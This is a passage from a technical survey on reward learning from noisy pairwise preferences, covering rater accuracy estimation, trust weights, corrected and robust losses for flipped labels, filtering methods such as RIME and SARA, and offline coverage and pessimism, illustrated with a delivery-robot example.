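Suppose a rater answers questions without end and someone has fixed the scale correctly. The learner then knows $\vartheta$ exactly, but it still has to infer $\theta$. If the prior gives each true weight a standard deviation of $s$, Bayes' rule gives

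$$\mathrm{sd}(\theta_i \mid \vartheta) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\lambda^2 + 1/s^2}},$$

which is close to $1/\lambda$ unless the prior was already precise. With $\lambda = 5$ and $s = 1$ it is 0.196, against 0.2 for $1/\lambda$. More labels cannot take the uncertainty about $\theta$ below this floor.

For the delivery robot, again with one feature per route, a rater with $\lambda = 5$ has the first two routes in the wrong order with probability

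$$\Phi\!\left(-\frac{0.4}{0.28}\right) \approx 8\%,$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution and 0.28 is the standard deviation of the perceived gap, $\sqrt{2}/\lambda$. No further labels from the same rater can reveal the mistake, because a well-informed rater would give the same answers in a town where the first route really was better.

Averaging the gaps perceived by four raters with independent errors halves the standard deviation of the error and reduces the risk of choosing the wrong option to about 0.2%. A majority vote among the same four, with ties broken by a coin toss, would still be wrong 1.8% of the time because it ignores how large each rater thinks the gap is. But the gaps must be on a common scale to be averaged, which requires knowing at least the raters' relative values of $\beta$.

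If the errors of any two raters have a correlation of 0.5, four raters together get the order wrong 3.7% of the time, and an unlimited number would still get it wrong 2.3% of the time. If their errors are identical, the risk stays at 8% however many raters there are. The spread between raters also gives an estimate of $\lambda$, but it reflects only the part of their error that they don't share. Raters who share a misconception agree closely, which inflates the estimate.

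### What three raters determine

Agreement between raters can reveal their accuracy even when nobody knows the right answers. Let three raters answer the same questions, and let rater $i$ be right with probability $a_i$, independently of the others. Two raters agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their agreement rate minus their disagreement rate is

$$c_{ij} = (2a_i - 1)(2a_j - 1).$$

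One such score is not enough to find two accuracies. A score of 0.48 fits accuracies of 0.9 and 0.8, but also 1.0 and 0.74. With three raters there are three scores and three unknowns. Suppose the scores are $c_{12} = 0.48$, $c_{13} = 0.32$ and $c_{23} = 0.24$, which correspond to agreement on 74%, 66% and 62% of the questions. Multiplying the two scores that involve rater 1 and dividing by the third leaves only rater 1's accuracy:

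$$(2a_1 - 1)^2 = \frac{c_{12}\,c_{13}}{c_{23}} = \frac{0.48 \times 0.32}{0.24} = 0.64.$$

Taking the positive root gives $2a_1 - 1 = 0.8$, so $a_1 = 0.9$. Dividing 0.48 and 0.32 by 0.8 gives 0.6 and 0.4 for the other two raters, so their accuracies are 0.8 and 0.7.

The negative root fits equally well and gives accuracies of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. Agreement alone cannot distinguish three good raters from three who reverse their answers, but a few questions with known answers can. A rater with an accuracy of 0.9 gets at least two of three such questions right 97% of the time. The calculation also needs a fair amount of data, since the estimate for rater 1 has a standard error of about 0.08 with 100 shared questions and about 0.025 with 1,000.

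Correlated errors do more damage than small samples. Suppose rater 1 is right 90% of the time and rater 2 is right 70% of the time, but rater 3 copies rater 2. The scores are then 0.32, 0.32 and 1, and the calculation gives the two copies an accuracy of 100% and the best rater 66%. A fourth rater allows a check, since independent errors imply

$$c_{12}c_{34} = c_{13}c_{24} = c_{14}c_{23},$$

and copying breaks this. But the check cannot detect a misconception that everyone shares. If all the raters believe the first route is better and make independent slips around that belief, the equations hold perfectly, and the "accuracies" measure how well each rater follows the common mistake.

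Hard comparisons also produce correlated errors, even among raters who work alone. Suppose three raters with $\beta = 5$ compare pairs whose returns differ by 0.4 half the time and by 0.1 the other half. Their true accuracy is 75%, but the calculation gives 78% because they tend to fail on the same close pairs. A model in which accuracy depends on the gap in returns avoids this error.

### From crowd models to trust weights

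Statisticians were estimating the error rates of observers long before preference-based reinforcement learning existed. Dawid and Skene published a method in 1979 that alternates between two steps: it infers the probable right answers from the current estimates of each observer's accuracy, then re-estimates the accuracies from those answers. Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, describe how later work carried the idea over to comparisons. Crowd-BT, from 2013, gives rater $k$ a probability $q_k$ of reporting the label that the Bradley–Terry model produces:

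$$\Pr(i \succ j) = q_k\,\sigma(\Delta) + (1 - q_k)\,\sigma(-\Delta),$$

where $\Delta$ is the difference in score between the two items. This is the flip rate from the previous section, with $\epsilon = 1 - q_k$, and it has the same ceiling. Other crowd models use $\sigma(w_k \Delta)$ instead, where $w_k$ acts as a $\beta$ that can be negative. These models score a fixed list of items, so they cannot assign a reward to a trajectory that nobody has compared.

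Hosseini and colleagues put the signed weight into a neural reward model, which can. Their method learns the reward and one trust weight per rater together. Each answer shifts the weight in proportion to

$$\big(y - \sigma(w_k \Delta)\big)\,\Delta,$$

where $\Delta$ is now the difference in estimated return, and $y$ is 1 if the rater preferred the first trajectory and 0 otherwise. Suppose $w_k = 1$ and the reward model puts the first trajectory 2.0 ahead, so that the predicted probability is 88%. An answer that agrees moves the weight up by 0.24 units and one that disagrees moves it down by 1.76. If the rater agrees 88% of the time, the shifts cancel. The weight of a rater who answers at random drifts towards zero, and the weight of a rater who consistently prefers the worse trajectory becomes negative, which turns their labels the right way round.

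Hosseini and colleagues prove that, under this model, unlimited data determines the rewards and the trust weights up to a constant, a common scale and a common sign. This requires a chain of comparisons that links all the trajectories. The raters must also be linked by pairs of trajectories that they have both judged and that differ in return. Setting the largest weight to 1 or −1 fixes the scale. The sign remains undetermined, as in the three-rater calculation, and here the wrong choice trains the robot to do the opposite of what people want.

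The method relies on a majority to choose the sign. It starts with every reward at zero and all raters weighted equally, so the first update works like a majority vote. After that, raters who agree with the estimated reward gain weight. In 200 simulated runs with three reliable raters and one adversary, the method found the right sign every time. When it started from a large random reward instead, it found the right sign in only 36% of runs, because the early weights favored whichever raters happened to agree with that reward. With one reliable rater and three adversaries, starting from zero led to the wrong sign in every run. Across all possible mixtures of ten raters, starting from zero succeeded about 99% of the time when reliable raters outnumbered adversaries.

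Trust weights also improved the learned policies. In one task, a robot arm had to sweep an object into a hole, and one of the four simulated raters was an adversary. The trust-weight method succeeded about 85% of the time, compared with 100% for training on the true reward. A standard learner that weights all raters equally stayed near zero. RIME, which filters out suspicious labels one by one, reached about half the success rate of the trust-weight method. The advantage shrank when a rater who answered at random replaced the adversary.

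A consistent adversary can be more useful than a coin-flipper. On a walking task with 500 comparisons, the return was 533 with two reliable raters, two coin-flippers and an adversary, but 263 when a third coin-flipper replaced the adversary. The benefit depends on consistency. When the adversary reversed preferences only a quarter or half of the time, its weight settled at or slightly above zero, so its answers had little or no effect.

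In the robot experiments, no two raters judged the same pair, so the identifiability theorem does not apply, and only the shared reward model connects their answers. Every simulated rater knew the true reward and either followed, reversed or ignored it, so the weights estimate a signed $\beta$. The tests did not include raters who shared a wrong idea of the reward. If most raters shared one, the method would give more weight to those who agreed with it and less to those with a more accurate idea.

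### Choosing which rater to ask

Estimates of competence can also guide whom to ask. *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* (2023) assumes that every rater's $\beta$ is known in advance and studies which of them should judge each pair. The obvious choice is the rater with the highest $\beta$, but a very consistent rater reveals only which option is better and not by how much. For a rater with known $\beta$, the Fisher information in one answer about a gap $\Delta$, which measures how precisely the answer helps to estimate it, is

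$$\beta^2\, p\,(1 - p), \qquad p = \sigma(\beta\Delta).$$

The information an answer gives about the size of the gap $\Delta$ peaks when $\beta\Delta$ is about 2.4, where the rater is right 92% of the time. For the gap of 0.4 between the first two routes, the best rater for measuring its size therefore has $\beta = 6$. One answer from a rater with $\beta = 50$ settles the order of the two routes but gives almost no information about the size of the gap.

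*Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning* (Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues, 2023) also considers when to ask a rater at all. At each step, the learner either takes an action, whose reward is unobserved, or accepts a penalty to ask a chosen rater about a random pair. It keeps a probability distribution over the possible rewards and simulates future steps to decide which option is worth more. In the main example, a system recommends conferences to a student and can consult three professors with $\beta$ values of 0, 0.01 and 50. The system needs to estimate how much more relevant one type of paper is than another, because each conference offers a different mix.

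Over 20 such problems with 1,000 steps each, the learner that chose its rater earned more reward and estimated relevance much more accurately than one given random professors, which typically failed to find the best conference. This gain probably came from avoiding the two nearly useless professors. Freedman and colleagues suggest that the noisier professor is sometimes the more informative one, for the reason above. That is true in principle, but a professor with $\beta = 0.01$ answers almost at random. Telling a relevance gap of 3 from a gap of 1 would require distinguishing preference rates of 50.75% and 50.25%, which takes about 40,000 answers.

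The comparison methods that explored for a fixed period were similarly handicapped because they based their estimates on the professor with $\beta = 0.01$. With 100 or 200 steps of exploration, they still recommended the best conference about as often as the active learner, but collected less reward along the way.

Querying raters also has a cost. In a simulated vaccine trial, where medical tests of varying cost and reliability served as the raters, a method that vaccinated at random and never tested anyone earned slightly more on average than active selection. The random method avoided the cost of testing but did not identify which vaccine worked best.

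### What a wrong model of the rater does to the reward

With one rater, a wrong $\beta$ only rescales the estimated reward, so a robot that picks the route with the highest reward still picks the same one. The scale matters when the learner weighs the reward against something else, such as a cost or the penalty for deviating from a reference policy.

Treating raters with different $\beta$ as if they were one rater can change the estimated order of the routes. Suppose the logs also contained the third route. A careful rater with $\beta = 5$ compares the second route with the first and prefers the second 88% of the time. A careless rater with $\beta = 1$ compares the third with the first and prefers the third 69% of the time. A learner that assumes $\beta = 1$ for both puts the second route 2.0 ahead of the first and the third only 0.8 ahead, so it picks the second route even though the third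 is better. Using a separate $\beta$ for each rater would correct this, but the learner can estimate the ratio of the two values only if both raters judge a common pair, which is the overlap that the theorem of Hosseini and colleagues requires. Many systems pool raters in this way. Freedman and colleagues cite three influential language-model projects that modelled all feedback as coming from one rater, even though disagreement rates among raters and researchers were 23% to 37%.

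Overestimating $\lambda$ makes the learner too confident. Suppose a rater with $\lambda = 5$ believes the first route is better by 0.1. A learner with a vague prior and the right $\lambda$ gives a 64% probability that the first route is better. With $\lambda = 50$, the probability rises to 99.98%. In both papers, Agnihotri and colleagues report that their algorithms still beat the alternatives when given a wrong $\lambda$, and in 2026 they conclude that an exact estimate is unnecessary. But the simulated rater in those tests had a true $\lambda$ of 1,000, so each of the rater's weights was off by only about 0.001. Trusting such a rater too much does almost no harm, and the tests do not show what happens with a rater who has real misconceptions.

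A nearly correct model of the rater may not guarantee a nearly correct reward. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) showed in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* that this guarantee fails in the worst case for demonstrations, where a person performs the task and the learner infers the reward from their actions. For any task with continuous actions and any dataset, they construct a person whose behaviour is arbitrarily close to the assumed model but whose true reward is far from the inferred one. The construction changes the person's behaviour only at the exact actions in the data, so it is unlikely to describe a real person.

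Under a smoothness condition, they prove a more useful result:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\tilde\theta - \theta\|^2 \;\le\; \frac{2}{c}\;\mathbb{E}\,\big[\mathrm{KL}(\text{true behaviour}\,\|\,\text{assumed behaviour})\big].$$

Here $\tilde\theta$ is the inferred reward and $c$ measures how sharply the log-probability of an action curves as the reward parameters change. Halving the error in the model of the person halves the bound. Hong and colleagues also found in simulations and with real human demonstrations that small modelling errors did not cause large errors in the inferred reward. The theorem does not cover comparisons, and a version that did would need questions that test every part of the reward. If no question involves the third route, changing its value does not change the likelihood, so $c$ is zero and the bound places no limit on the error.

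Large errors in the model can make the inferred reward much worse. *Human irrationality* (2021) found this in random decision problems and a simulated driving task when people who plan only a short way ahead were treated as far-sighted but noisy. Assuming the right kind of error often gave much better results, even when the assumed strength was wrong. If the same holds for comparisons, replacing the summed-reward model would matter more than estimating $\beta$ precisely for raters who judge clips by the quality of the decisions, as in the delivery game of Knox and colleagues.

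## How can a reward model be trained on wrong labels?

The trust weights in the previous section require a record of who gave each label. Many datasets lack this record or have only one rater, so the learner has a single pool of labels with no indication of which are wrong. Methods for training on such a pool differ mainly in what they assume about the errors.

### Correcting the loss for a known flip rate

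Let $z$ be the estimated return of the recorded winner minus that of the loser, so that the ordinary loss is $\ell(z) = -\log\sigma(z)$. If a flip has reversed the label, the loss should have been $\ell(-z)$. When every label has the same known chance $\epsilon$ of a flip, a weighted sum $a\,\ell(z) + b\,\ell(-z)$ can equal the loss on the intended label on average. For that, the intended label's loss needs a total weight of 1 and the opposite label's loss a total weight of 0:

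$$(1-\epsilon)\,a + \epsilon\, b = 1, \qquad (1-\epsilon)\,b + \epsilon\, a = 0.$$

Solving for $a$ and $b$ gives the corrected loss of Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*:

$$\hat\ell(z) = \frac{(1-\epsilon)\,\ell(z) - \epsilon\,\ell(-z)}{1-2\epsilon}.$$

They derived it for DPO, which trains the policy directly on comparisons, but it works equally well for a reward model.

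With $\epsilon = 0.2$, the weights are 1.33 and −0.33. Suppose the model scores the intended winner 2.0 higher than the loser. The ordinary loss is then 0.13 for a correct label and 2.13 for a flipped one, and the weighted loss is −0.54 and 2.79 respectively. Four labels in five are correct, so the average weighted loss is $0.8 \times (-0.54) + 0.2 \times 2.79 = 0.13$, the same as the ordinary loss for a correct label.

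Individual labels scatter around this average, and the scatter grows as $\epsilon$ approaches one half. The two contributions differ by $|z|/(1-2\epsilon)$, so the variance is

$$\frac{\epsilon(1-\epsilon)\,z^2}{(1-2\epsilon)^2}.$$

In the example, the standard deviation is 1.3 at a flip rate of 0.2, 4.9 at 0.4 and 9.9 at 0.45. Chowdhury and colleagues point out that the variance stays bounded, but they calculate it before dividing by $1-2\epsilon$. Without that division, the useful signal shrinks instead. Their error bound implies that, if the data covers the relevant features well, matching the guarantee for clean labels takes $1/(1-2\epsilon)^2$ times as many comparisons, which is 2.8 times as many at 0.2 and 25 times at 0.4.

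The corrected loss also simplifies to $\ell(z) - \frac{\epsilon}{1-2\epsilon}\,z$, where $z$ is the recorded winner's lead. At $\epsilon = 0.2$, this subtracts $z/3$ from the ordinary loss for every pair. A network flexible enough to set $z$ separately for each pair could lower the corrected loss without limit by increasing every $z$, including those for wrongly labeled pairs. The proofs avoid this problem by limiting the size of the parameters.

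A wrong flip rate can cause similar errors. Suppose the rater with $\beta = 5$ prefers the second route to the first 88% of the time, and flipping 20% of the labels lowers the recorded share to 73%. The ordinary loss then gives an estimated gap of 0.99 instead of 2.0. The corrected loss gives 2.0 if $\epsilon$ is set to 0.2 and 1.3 if it is set to 0.1. The estimate grows without limit if $\epsilon$ is set to 0.3, because a 30% flip rate cannot produce a recorded share above 70%. Chowdhury and colleagues assume that the learner knows $\epsilon$ and suggest tuning it by cross-validation in practice.

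Label smoothing looks almost the same but has a plus sign:

$$(1-\epsilon)\,\ell(z) + \epsilon\,\ell(-z).$$

Mitchell proposed label smoothing for DPO in 2023 under the name conservative DPO. At $\epsilon = 0.2$ it treats each label as 80% certain, so a single label never pushes $z$ above 1.39. This protects against overconfidence but doesn't correct for flipped labels. In the route example, the estimated gap shrinks further, from 0.99 to 0.56. Smoothing is therefore biased, but it avoids the instability of the unbiased corrected loss.

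Chowdhury and colleagues compared the corrected loss with label smoothing on film reviews. A small language model, GPT-2 Large, was trained to continue the opening of a review in a positive tone, and a sentiment classifier supplied the true reward. They randomly flipped 40% of the labels in 10,000 training comparisons. DPO with the corrected loss reached an average reward of 0.99, the same as DPO on clean labels, while ordinary DPO reached 0.88 and DPO with smoothing 0.83. When they trained a separate reward model first, the final policies scored 0.94 with the corrected loss, 0.87 with smoothing and 0.78 with the ordinary loss. Smoothing therefore helped the reward model but not DPO. The task suits the correction because every pair was equally likely to be flipped and the researchers had removed pairs with nearly equal rewards.

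### Removing or reversing suspect labels

*RIME* needs no flip rate. It relies on the tendency of neural networks to learn general patterns before they memorise exceptions, which means that a randomly flipped label usually has a large loss early in training. If every clean label has a loss of at most $\rho$, the model gives each intended answer a probability of at least $e^{-\rho}$. A flipped label must then have a loss of at least

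$$-\log(1 - e^{-\rho}) \approx -\log\rho + \rho/2.$$

With $\rho = 0.1$, clean labels have losses below 0.1 and flipped ones above 2.35, so they are easy to separate. The two ranges meet at $\rho = 0.69$, where the model does no better than chance on the hardest clean pair.

At each update, the method computes the loss $\ell_i$ of every label under the current reward model and applies this rule:

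- If $\ell_i < \tau_{\text{lower}}$, keep the label.
- If $\ell_i > \tau_{\text{upper}}$, reverse the label and train on the reversed version.
- Otherwise, leave the pair out.

The upper threshold is a fixed setting. The lower one changes during training:

$$\tau_{\text{lower}} = -\log\rho + \alpha\rho + c_t\, s.$$

Here $\rho$ is the largest loss among the labels trusted at the last update, $\alpha$ is a setting between 0 and 0.5, and $s$ is the standard deviation of the losses. The last term, whose weight $c_t$ falls over time, allows for clean labels that have large losses only because the policy has reached unfamiliar states.

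The filter works only if the reward model already agrees with most of the correct labels, since a bad early model would discard good labels and then learn from the rest. *RIME* therefore first trains the reward model, before any labels arrive, to predict a bonus for reaching unfamiliar states. This gives the filter a better start than random weights, although novelty may have little to do with what raters want.

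*Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Kethireddy and Das, 2026) independently tests *RIME* under random flips, the kind of noise it was built for. It compares RIME with PEBBLE, the 2021 algorithm without denoising that RIME builds on. Filtering clearly helped on the harder tasks, but not on every task. With 10% flips on a four-legged walking robot, RIME earned a return of 575 and PEBBLE 268. With 30% flips on a task where a robot arm uses a hammer, RIME earned 2,391 and PEBBLE 437. But on a running cheetah with 30% flips the two were nearly equal, at 473 and 466, and on a two-legged walker PEBBLE was ahead, 535 to 363. Each figure averages five runs that varied widely.

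### An error term for each pair

Bukharin and colleagues took another approach in 2024. As Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, describe it, the learner fits the noise together with the reward and assumes that the noise is sparse, meaning that it affects only a few pairs. A simple version gives each pair an error term $\delta_i \ge 0$ and minimises

$$\sum_i \big[\ell(z_i + \delta_i) + \mu\,\delta_i\big],$$

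where the penalty $\mu$, between 0 and 1, is the price of excusing a label. With $\mu = 0.5$, the best error term is zero whenever the model agrees with the label. When the model contradicts the label, the best $\delta_i$ cancels the contradiction exactly.

This caps the influence of any one label on the reward. For a label that the model contradicts by 2.0, the slope of the ordinary loss is 0.88, while here the slope cannot exceed 0.5. In the route example with 20% flips, the estimated gap rises from 0.99 to 1.47, closer to the intended 2.0, without knowledge of the flip rate.

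With no flips, however, the same penalty gives a gap of 2.6, which is too large. The rater with $\beta = 5$ sometimes prefers the first route through ordinary carelessness, and the error terms account for those answers as if they were flipped labels. Choosing $\mu$ therefore requires knowing roughly how common flips are, and flips must be rare enough for the remaining labels to determine the reward.

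### Flip rates that depend on the pair

Xu and colleagues argue that people don't make mistakes at the same rate on every pair, and their own method estimates a flip rate $\epsilon_i$ for each one. It minimises

$$-\log\big[(1-\epsilon_i)\,\sigma(z_i) + \epsilon_i\,\sigma(-z_i)\big],$$

which is the negative log-probability of the recorded label once flips are taken into account. A logistic regression predicts $\epsilon_i$ from the lengths of the two responses, their probabilities under the language model and their estimated rewards. After a warm-up period, training alternates between this regression and the policy.

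This loss gives much less weight than the corrected loss to labels that look wrong. At a flip rate of 0.2, a label that the model contradicts by a reward gap of 2.0 produces a gradient of magnitude 1.21 under the corrected loss and 0.23 under this one. At a gap of 4.0, the gradient under this loss falls to 0.05, so the label has almost no effect. The corrected loss has a larger gradient for every label, right or wrong, and depends on the errors averaging out. If $\epsilon_i$ exceeds one half, the gradient under this loss changes sign, which amounts to reversing the label.

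The method is proven to learn the right preferences if the flip rates are right, and the right flip rates if the preferences are right, but neither guarantee shows that it can learn both from the same labels. If 73% of a rater's labels favour the second route, the rater could prefer it 88% of the time with 20% of labels flipped, or 73% of the time with no flips. Only the choice of features can separate these explanations, so whoever chooses them must know in advance what makes raters err. The features used here also stay the same when the two responses swap places, so they can represent more mistakes on long responses but not a bias towards the longer one.

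To test the method, Xu and colleagues gave each pair a flip score based on such features and reversed the pairs that scored above 0.8. They set the total share of flips between 0 and 40%. The table shows how often a small language model, Pythia-1B, correctly ranked clean test pairs from the UltraFeedback dataset.

| Training loss | No added flips | 20% flips | 40% flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 68% | 59% | 52% |
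| Label smoothing | 67% | 59% | 54% |
| Corrected loss | 70% | 62% | 48% |
| Pair-dependent flip rates | 73% | 70% | 71% |

With 40% of labels flipped, the corrected loss did slightly worse than chance, although it had done well on the film reviews at the same rate. Its only assumption, that flips are spread evenly, no longer held. The differences between methods were smaller when another language model judged the generated responses. At 40% flips, the new method won 70% of comparisons against the starting model, compared with 67% for smoothing and 64% for ordinary DPO.

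The test favours the new method because the rule reversed the label of every pair above the threshold. Pairs of the same kind were therefore all mislabelled, and a learner that recognises the kind can recover the original labels. This probably explains why accuracy hardly changed between 20% and 40%. Xu and colleagues made the task harder by giving the learner only the length features, but real raters are unlikely to make mistakes in such a regular pattern.

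### Rewarding similarity to preferred trajectories

Rajaram, Cotton and Sinz (2025), in *Similarity as Reward Alignment*, drop the Bradley–Terry model. Their method, SARA, splits the pairs into a set of preferred trajectories and a set of rejected ones, discarding the pairings. One neural network turns each trajectory into a vector, and a second combines the vectors of a group of trajectories into a single vector. In each pass through the data, SARA randomly divides each set into two halves and trains the networks so that the vectors for halves of the same set are similar to each other and far from those of the other set.

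After training, the networks compress the entire preferred set into one vector $e^*$. The reward at step $t$ is then

$$r_t = \cos(e_t, e^*),$$

where $e_t$ is the vector for the trajectory so far and the cosine measures how closely the two vectors point in the same direction. A mislabelled trajectory has little influence if it shares few features with the rest of the preferred set.

SARA does not need a flip rate, but most of the preferred trajectories must be good and have something in common. It also loses some ranking information. If the second route beats the first and loses to the third, it appears in both the preferred and non-preferred sets, which record its middle rank only indirectly.

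The main experiment used six offline tasks with simulated robots, each with at most 500 labelled pairs, and randomly flipped 10%, 20% or 40% of the labels. A standard offline algorithm then trained a policy on the estimated rewards. On logs from a one-legged hopping robot, SARA scored 85 without added flips and 83 with 20%. Preference Transformer, a reward model based on Bradley–Terry, fell from 74 to 50, and a version that drops the labels with the largest losses fell from 80 to 63. On another set of logs from the same robot, DPPO, which trains the policy without a reward model, scored 108 to SARA's 80 without added flips, but 29 to SARA's 85 with 20%.

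Across six tasks and four noise levels, SARA beat Preference Transformer in 16 of 24 cases, by 5.5 points on average, and Rajaram and colleagues report a significance level below 0.01. That test treats the 24 cases as independent, but the four cases from each task share the same logs and most of the same labels. If each task counted as one case, even winning all six would give a significance level of only 0.03. Better evidence for the mechanism comes from a version of SARA that compared individual trajectories instead of sets and then fitted a Bradley–Terry model. On the first hopper logs with 20% of labels flipped, it scored 64, against 83 for SARA, but it did about as well as SARA on the logs that contained many expert trajectories.

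Policy scores are also an imperfect measure of the learned rewards. On one walking task with 40% of the labels flipped, Preference Transformer's rewards correlated slightly negatively with the true rewards (−0.14), yet its policy still scored 94. This looks like another case of the survival instinct of offline learning. SARA's rewards had a correlation of 0.51 on the same task and its policy scored 109, so the scores understate how much better its rewards were.

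### When the errors follow a pattern

Most of these experiments flipped labels at random. Li and colleagues instead made the chance of a flip depend on the pair being compared, and called this feature-dependent noise. They used three walking or running tasks and three robot-arm tasks, with error rates from 10% to 40%. They tested only one denoising method, RIME, along with PEBBLE and two related methods: SURF, which adds labels predicted by its own reward model, and RUNE, which explores where the reward model is uncertain.

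The table gives the final returns of RIME and PEBBLE at an error rate of 30%, with RIME first in each pair of numbers.

| Noise type | Pairs most likely to have a wrong label | Cheetah | Four-legged robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | All equally | 473 / 466 | 313 / 130 |
| Distance | Similar states and actions | 381 / 399 | 214 / 136 |
| VAE | Similar after compression by a neural network | 369 / 490 | 230 / 185 |
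| Magnitude | Large differences in joint torque | 440 / 307 | 216 / 127 |
| Margin | Nearly equal returns under the current reward model | 182 / 322 | 195 / 146 |
| Distance hybrid | Distance and margin combined | 295 / 514 | 156 / 154 |
| VAE hybrid | VAE and margin combined | 433 / 440 | 150 / 102 |
| Magnitude hybrid | Magnitude and margin combined | 403 / 356 | 130 / 149 |

Patterned errors were often harder for RIME than uniformly random ones. In the walking and running tasks, RIME's return was lower with patterned errors than with random ones in 83% of comparisons at an error rate of 10%, 46% at 20%, 75% at 30% and 67% at 40%. These figures include an eighth kind of noise, designed to deceive RIME by flipping the labels that would have the smallest loss once flipped. This noise deceived RIME on most tasks, but on the two-legged walker RIME did better with it than with random flips.

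Li and colleagues' main result is that a method with no denoising can outperform a noise-robust one in most settings. Their final returns support this only for the cheetah, where PEBBLE beat RIME in 18 of 28 settings with patterned noise. PEBBLE won in only 8 of 28 on the walker, 4 of 28 on the four-legged robot and 9 of 48 on the robot-arm tasks, so RIME was ahead in about 70% of all settings. They also report that RIME was not consistently the best of the four methods in 94% of cheetah cases, 63% of walker cases and 56% of four-legged cases. The final returns give 81%, 50% and 28%, perhaps because the published percentages refer to whole learning curves.

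RIME could still fail severely. On the cheetah task with 40% distance-hybrid noise, its return was 0.04, compared with 280 for PEBBLE. With random flips at the same rate, RIME's return was 309. Filtering this way is risky when the kind of error in the data is unknown, because it can make a usable dataset useless.

Trusting small losses can fail for two reasons, the first of which applies to margin noise. If the reward model rates two trajectories as equal, either label has a loss of 0.69, so the loss doesn't show which label is right. With a threshold of 2.35, the filter keeps the label whether it is right or wrong. The wrong labels fall on the pairs where the model most needs correct ones, and training on them can make an uncertain model confidently wrong.

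The other reason is that the reward model may already have learned the raters' bias, such as a preference for trips filmed in daylight. Suppose it scores daylight at 5.0 and the second route's real advantage at 2.0. It then scores a daytime trip on the first route 3.0 higher than a night-time trip on the second. A biased label that favours the daytime trip has a loss of 0.05, so the filter keeps it. A correct label has a loss of 3.05, so the filter drops it, or reverses it if the upper threshold is low enough. The remaining labels favour daylight even more strongly, and the next update reinforces the error. SARA has the same weakness, because daylight would be one of the features the preferred trajectories share.

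Patterned errors usually do little harm when they occur between similar trajectories, because the returns are similar too. Li and colleagues saw this when they used vision-language models as raters. On a pole-balancing task, the smallest model mislabelled 46% of pairs, mostly ones with nearly identical images, and the policy trained on its labels reached a return of −201. With the same share of random errors, the return was −2,237. On a harder football task, the models mislabelled 30% to 46% of pairs and none of the policies succeeded.

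On the walker with distance noise, Li and colleagues also tried leaving out the most similar pairs. When the learner knew the type of noise and its rate, leaving out that fraction of pairs consistently beat RIME alone. When the rate was unknown, training on only the least similar half of the pairs still helped at error rates of 30% and 40%. Both versions depend on knowing which pairs confuse the rater, which can't be learned from the labels alone. Someone would have to check a sample of the labels against answers from a more reliable source.

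## What can a fixed dataset guarantee when it misses some states?

Correcting every wrong label would not help the delivery robot with its third route, because the logs contain no trips along it. If nobody can collect new trips, the learner has to choose a policy from data that covers some policies well and others not at all. Any guarantee then depends on how well the data covers the policy in question.

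### How to measure coverage

Let $d^\pi(\tau)$ be the probability that a policy $\pi$ produces the trajectory $\tau$, and $\mu(\tau)$ the probability that the behaviour policy produces it. The per-trajectory concentrability coefficient is the largest ratio between the two:

$$C_{\text{tr}}(\pi) = \max_\tau \frac{d^\pi(\tau)}{\mu(\tau)}.$$

If half the logged trips follow the first route and half the second, a policy that always takes the second route has a coefficient of 2. If only one trip in a hundred followed the second route, the coefficient would be 100, and a thousand trips would contain about ten useful examples instead of 500. The coefficient for the third route is infinite because no logged trip follows it.

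The per-step coefficient compares visits to single states and actions. If $d^\pi_h(s,a)$ is the probability that the policy is in state $s$ and takes action $a$ at step $h$, and $\mu_h(s,a)$ is the same probability in the data, then

$$C_{\text{st}}(\pi) = \max_{h,s,a} \frac{d^\pi_h(s,a)}{\mu_h(s,a)}.$$

The per-step coefficient is never larger than the per-trajectory coefficient and can be far smaller. Suppose each trip has ten junctions and the behaviour policy turned left or right at random at each one. A policy that always turns left has a per-step coefficient of 2, because half the logged trips turned left at any given junction. Its per-trajectory coefficient is $2^{10} = 1{,}024$, and a thousand logged trips would contain about one that turned left at every junction. *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Uehara and colleagues, 2023) shows that for any $C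 \ge 1$ there are problems with a per-step coefficient of $C$ and a per-trajectory coefficient of $C^H$.

In ordinary offline reinforcement learning, where the logs record a reward after every step, per-step coverage can be enough, as Jiang and Xie (2025) explain in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*. A learner that tracks states can combine a left turn from one trip with the next left turn from another, because both trips pass through the same junction. A learner that reweights whole trajectories can't do this, and the data it needs can grow exponentially with episode length, which Jiang and Xie call the "curse of horizon".

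Each coefficient describes one policy. All-policy coverage requires a finite coefficient for every policy the learner might consider, and the robot's logs fail this test because of the third route. Single-policy coverage requires one only for the policy the learner has to match, so the same logs pass if that policy takes the second route.

### Why the best-fitting reward can mislead

A greedy learner fits a reward model and picks the policy with the highest estimated return. Since the logs don't determine the third route's return, its estimate depends on arbitrary factors such as the network's random starting weights, and the learner takes that route whenever its estimate is higher than the second route's. The more unlogged routes there are, the more likely the learner is to choose one. If each of ten unlogged routes has an independent 30% chance of a higher estimate than the best logged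 route, there is a 97% chance that at least one has a higher estimate.

A pessimistic learner judges each policy by the worst case consistent with the data. The logs don't rule out that the third route is terrible, so the learner picks the second. It has no regret against the logged routes and a simple regret of 0.4 against the third.

Pessimism can lower expected return. If the third route is worth either 1.4 or 0.1, taking it has the higher expected return whenever the probability of 1.4 exceeds 69%. A pessimistic learner ignores that probability and avoids the route because it might be worth only 0.1.

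Greedy learning can also fail when the data covers the best option well. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) proves this with four options whose reward is a weighted sum of features. The true weights are −1 for feature 1 and 0.1 for feature 2.

| Option | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | −0.9 |
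| B | 1 | 0 | −1.0 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 1 | 0.1 |

All but one of the comparisons are between A and B, and the last is between B and C. The rater wrongly prefers B to C with probability $\sigma(-1)$, or 27%. When that happens, the best-fitting reward gives feature 1 a positive weight, and the greedy learner picks A or B at a cost of at least 1.0. Further comparisons of A and B can't correct the mistake, so the expected regret stays near 0.27 however large the dataset becomes. (The theorem itself promises only that it is at least 0.1.)

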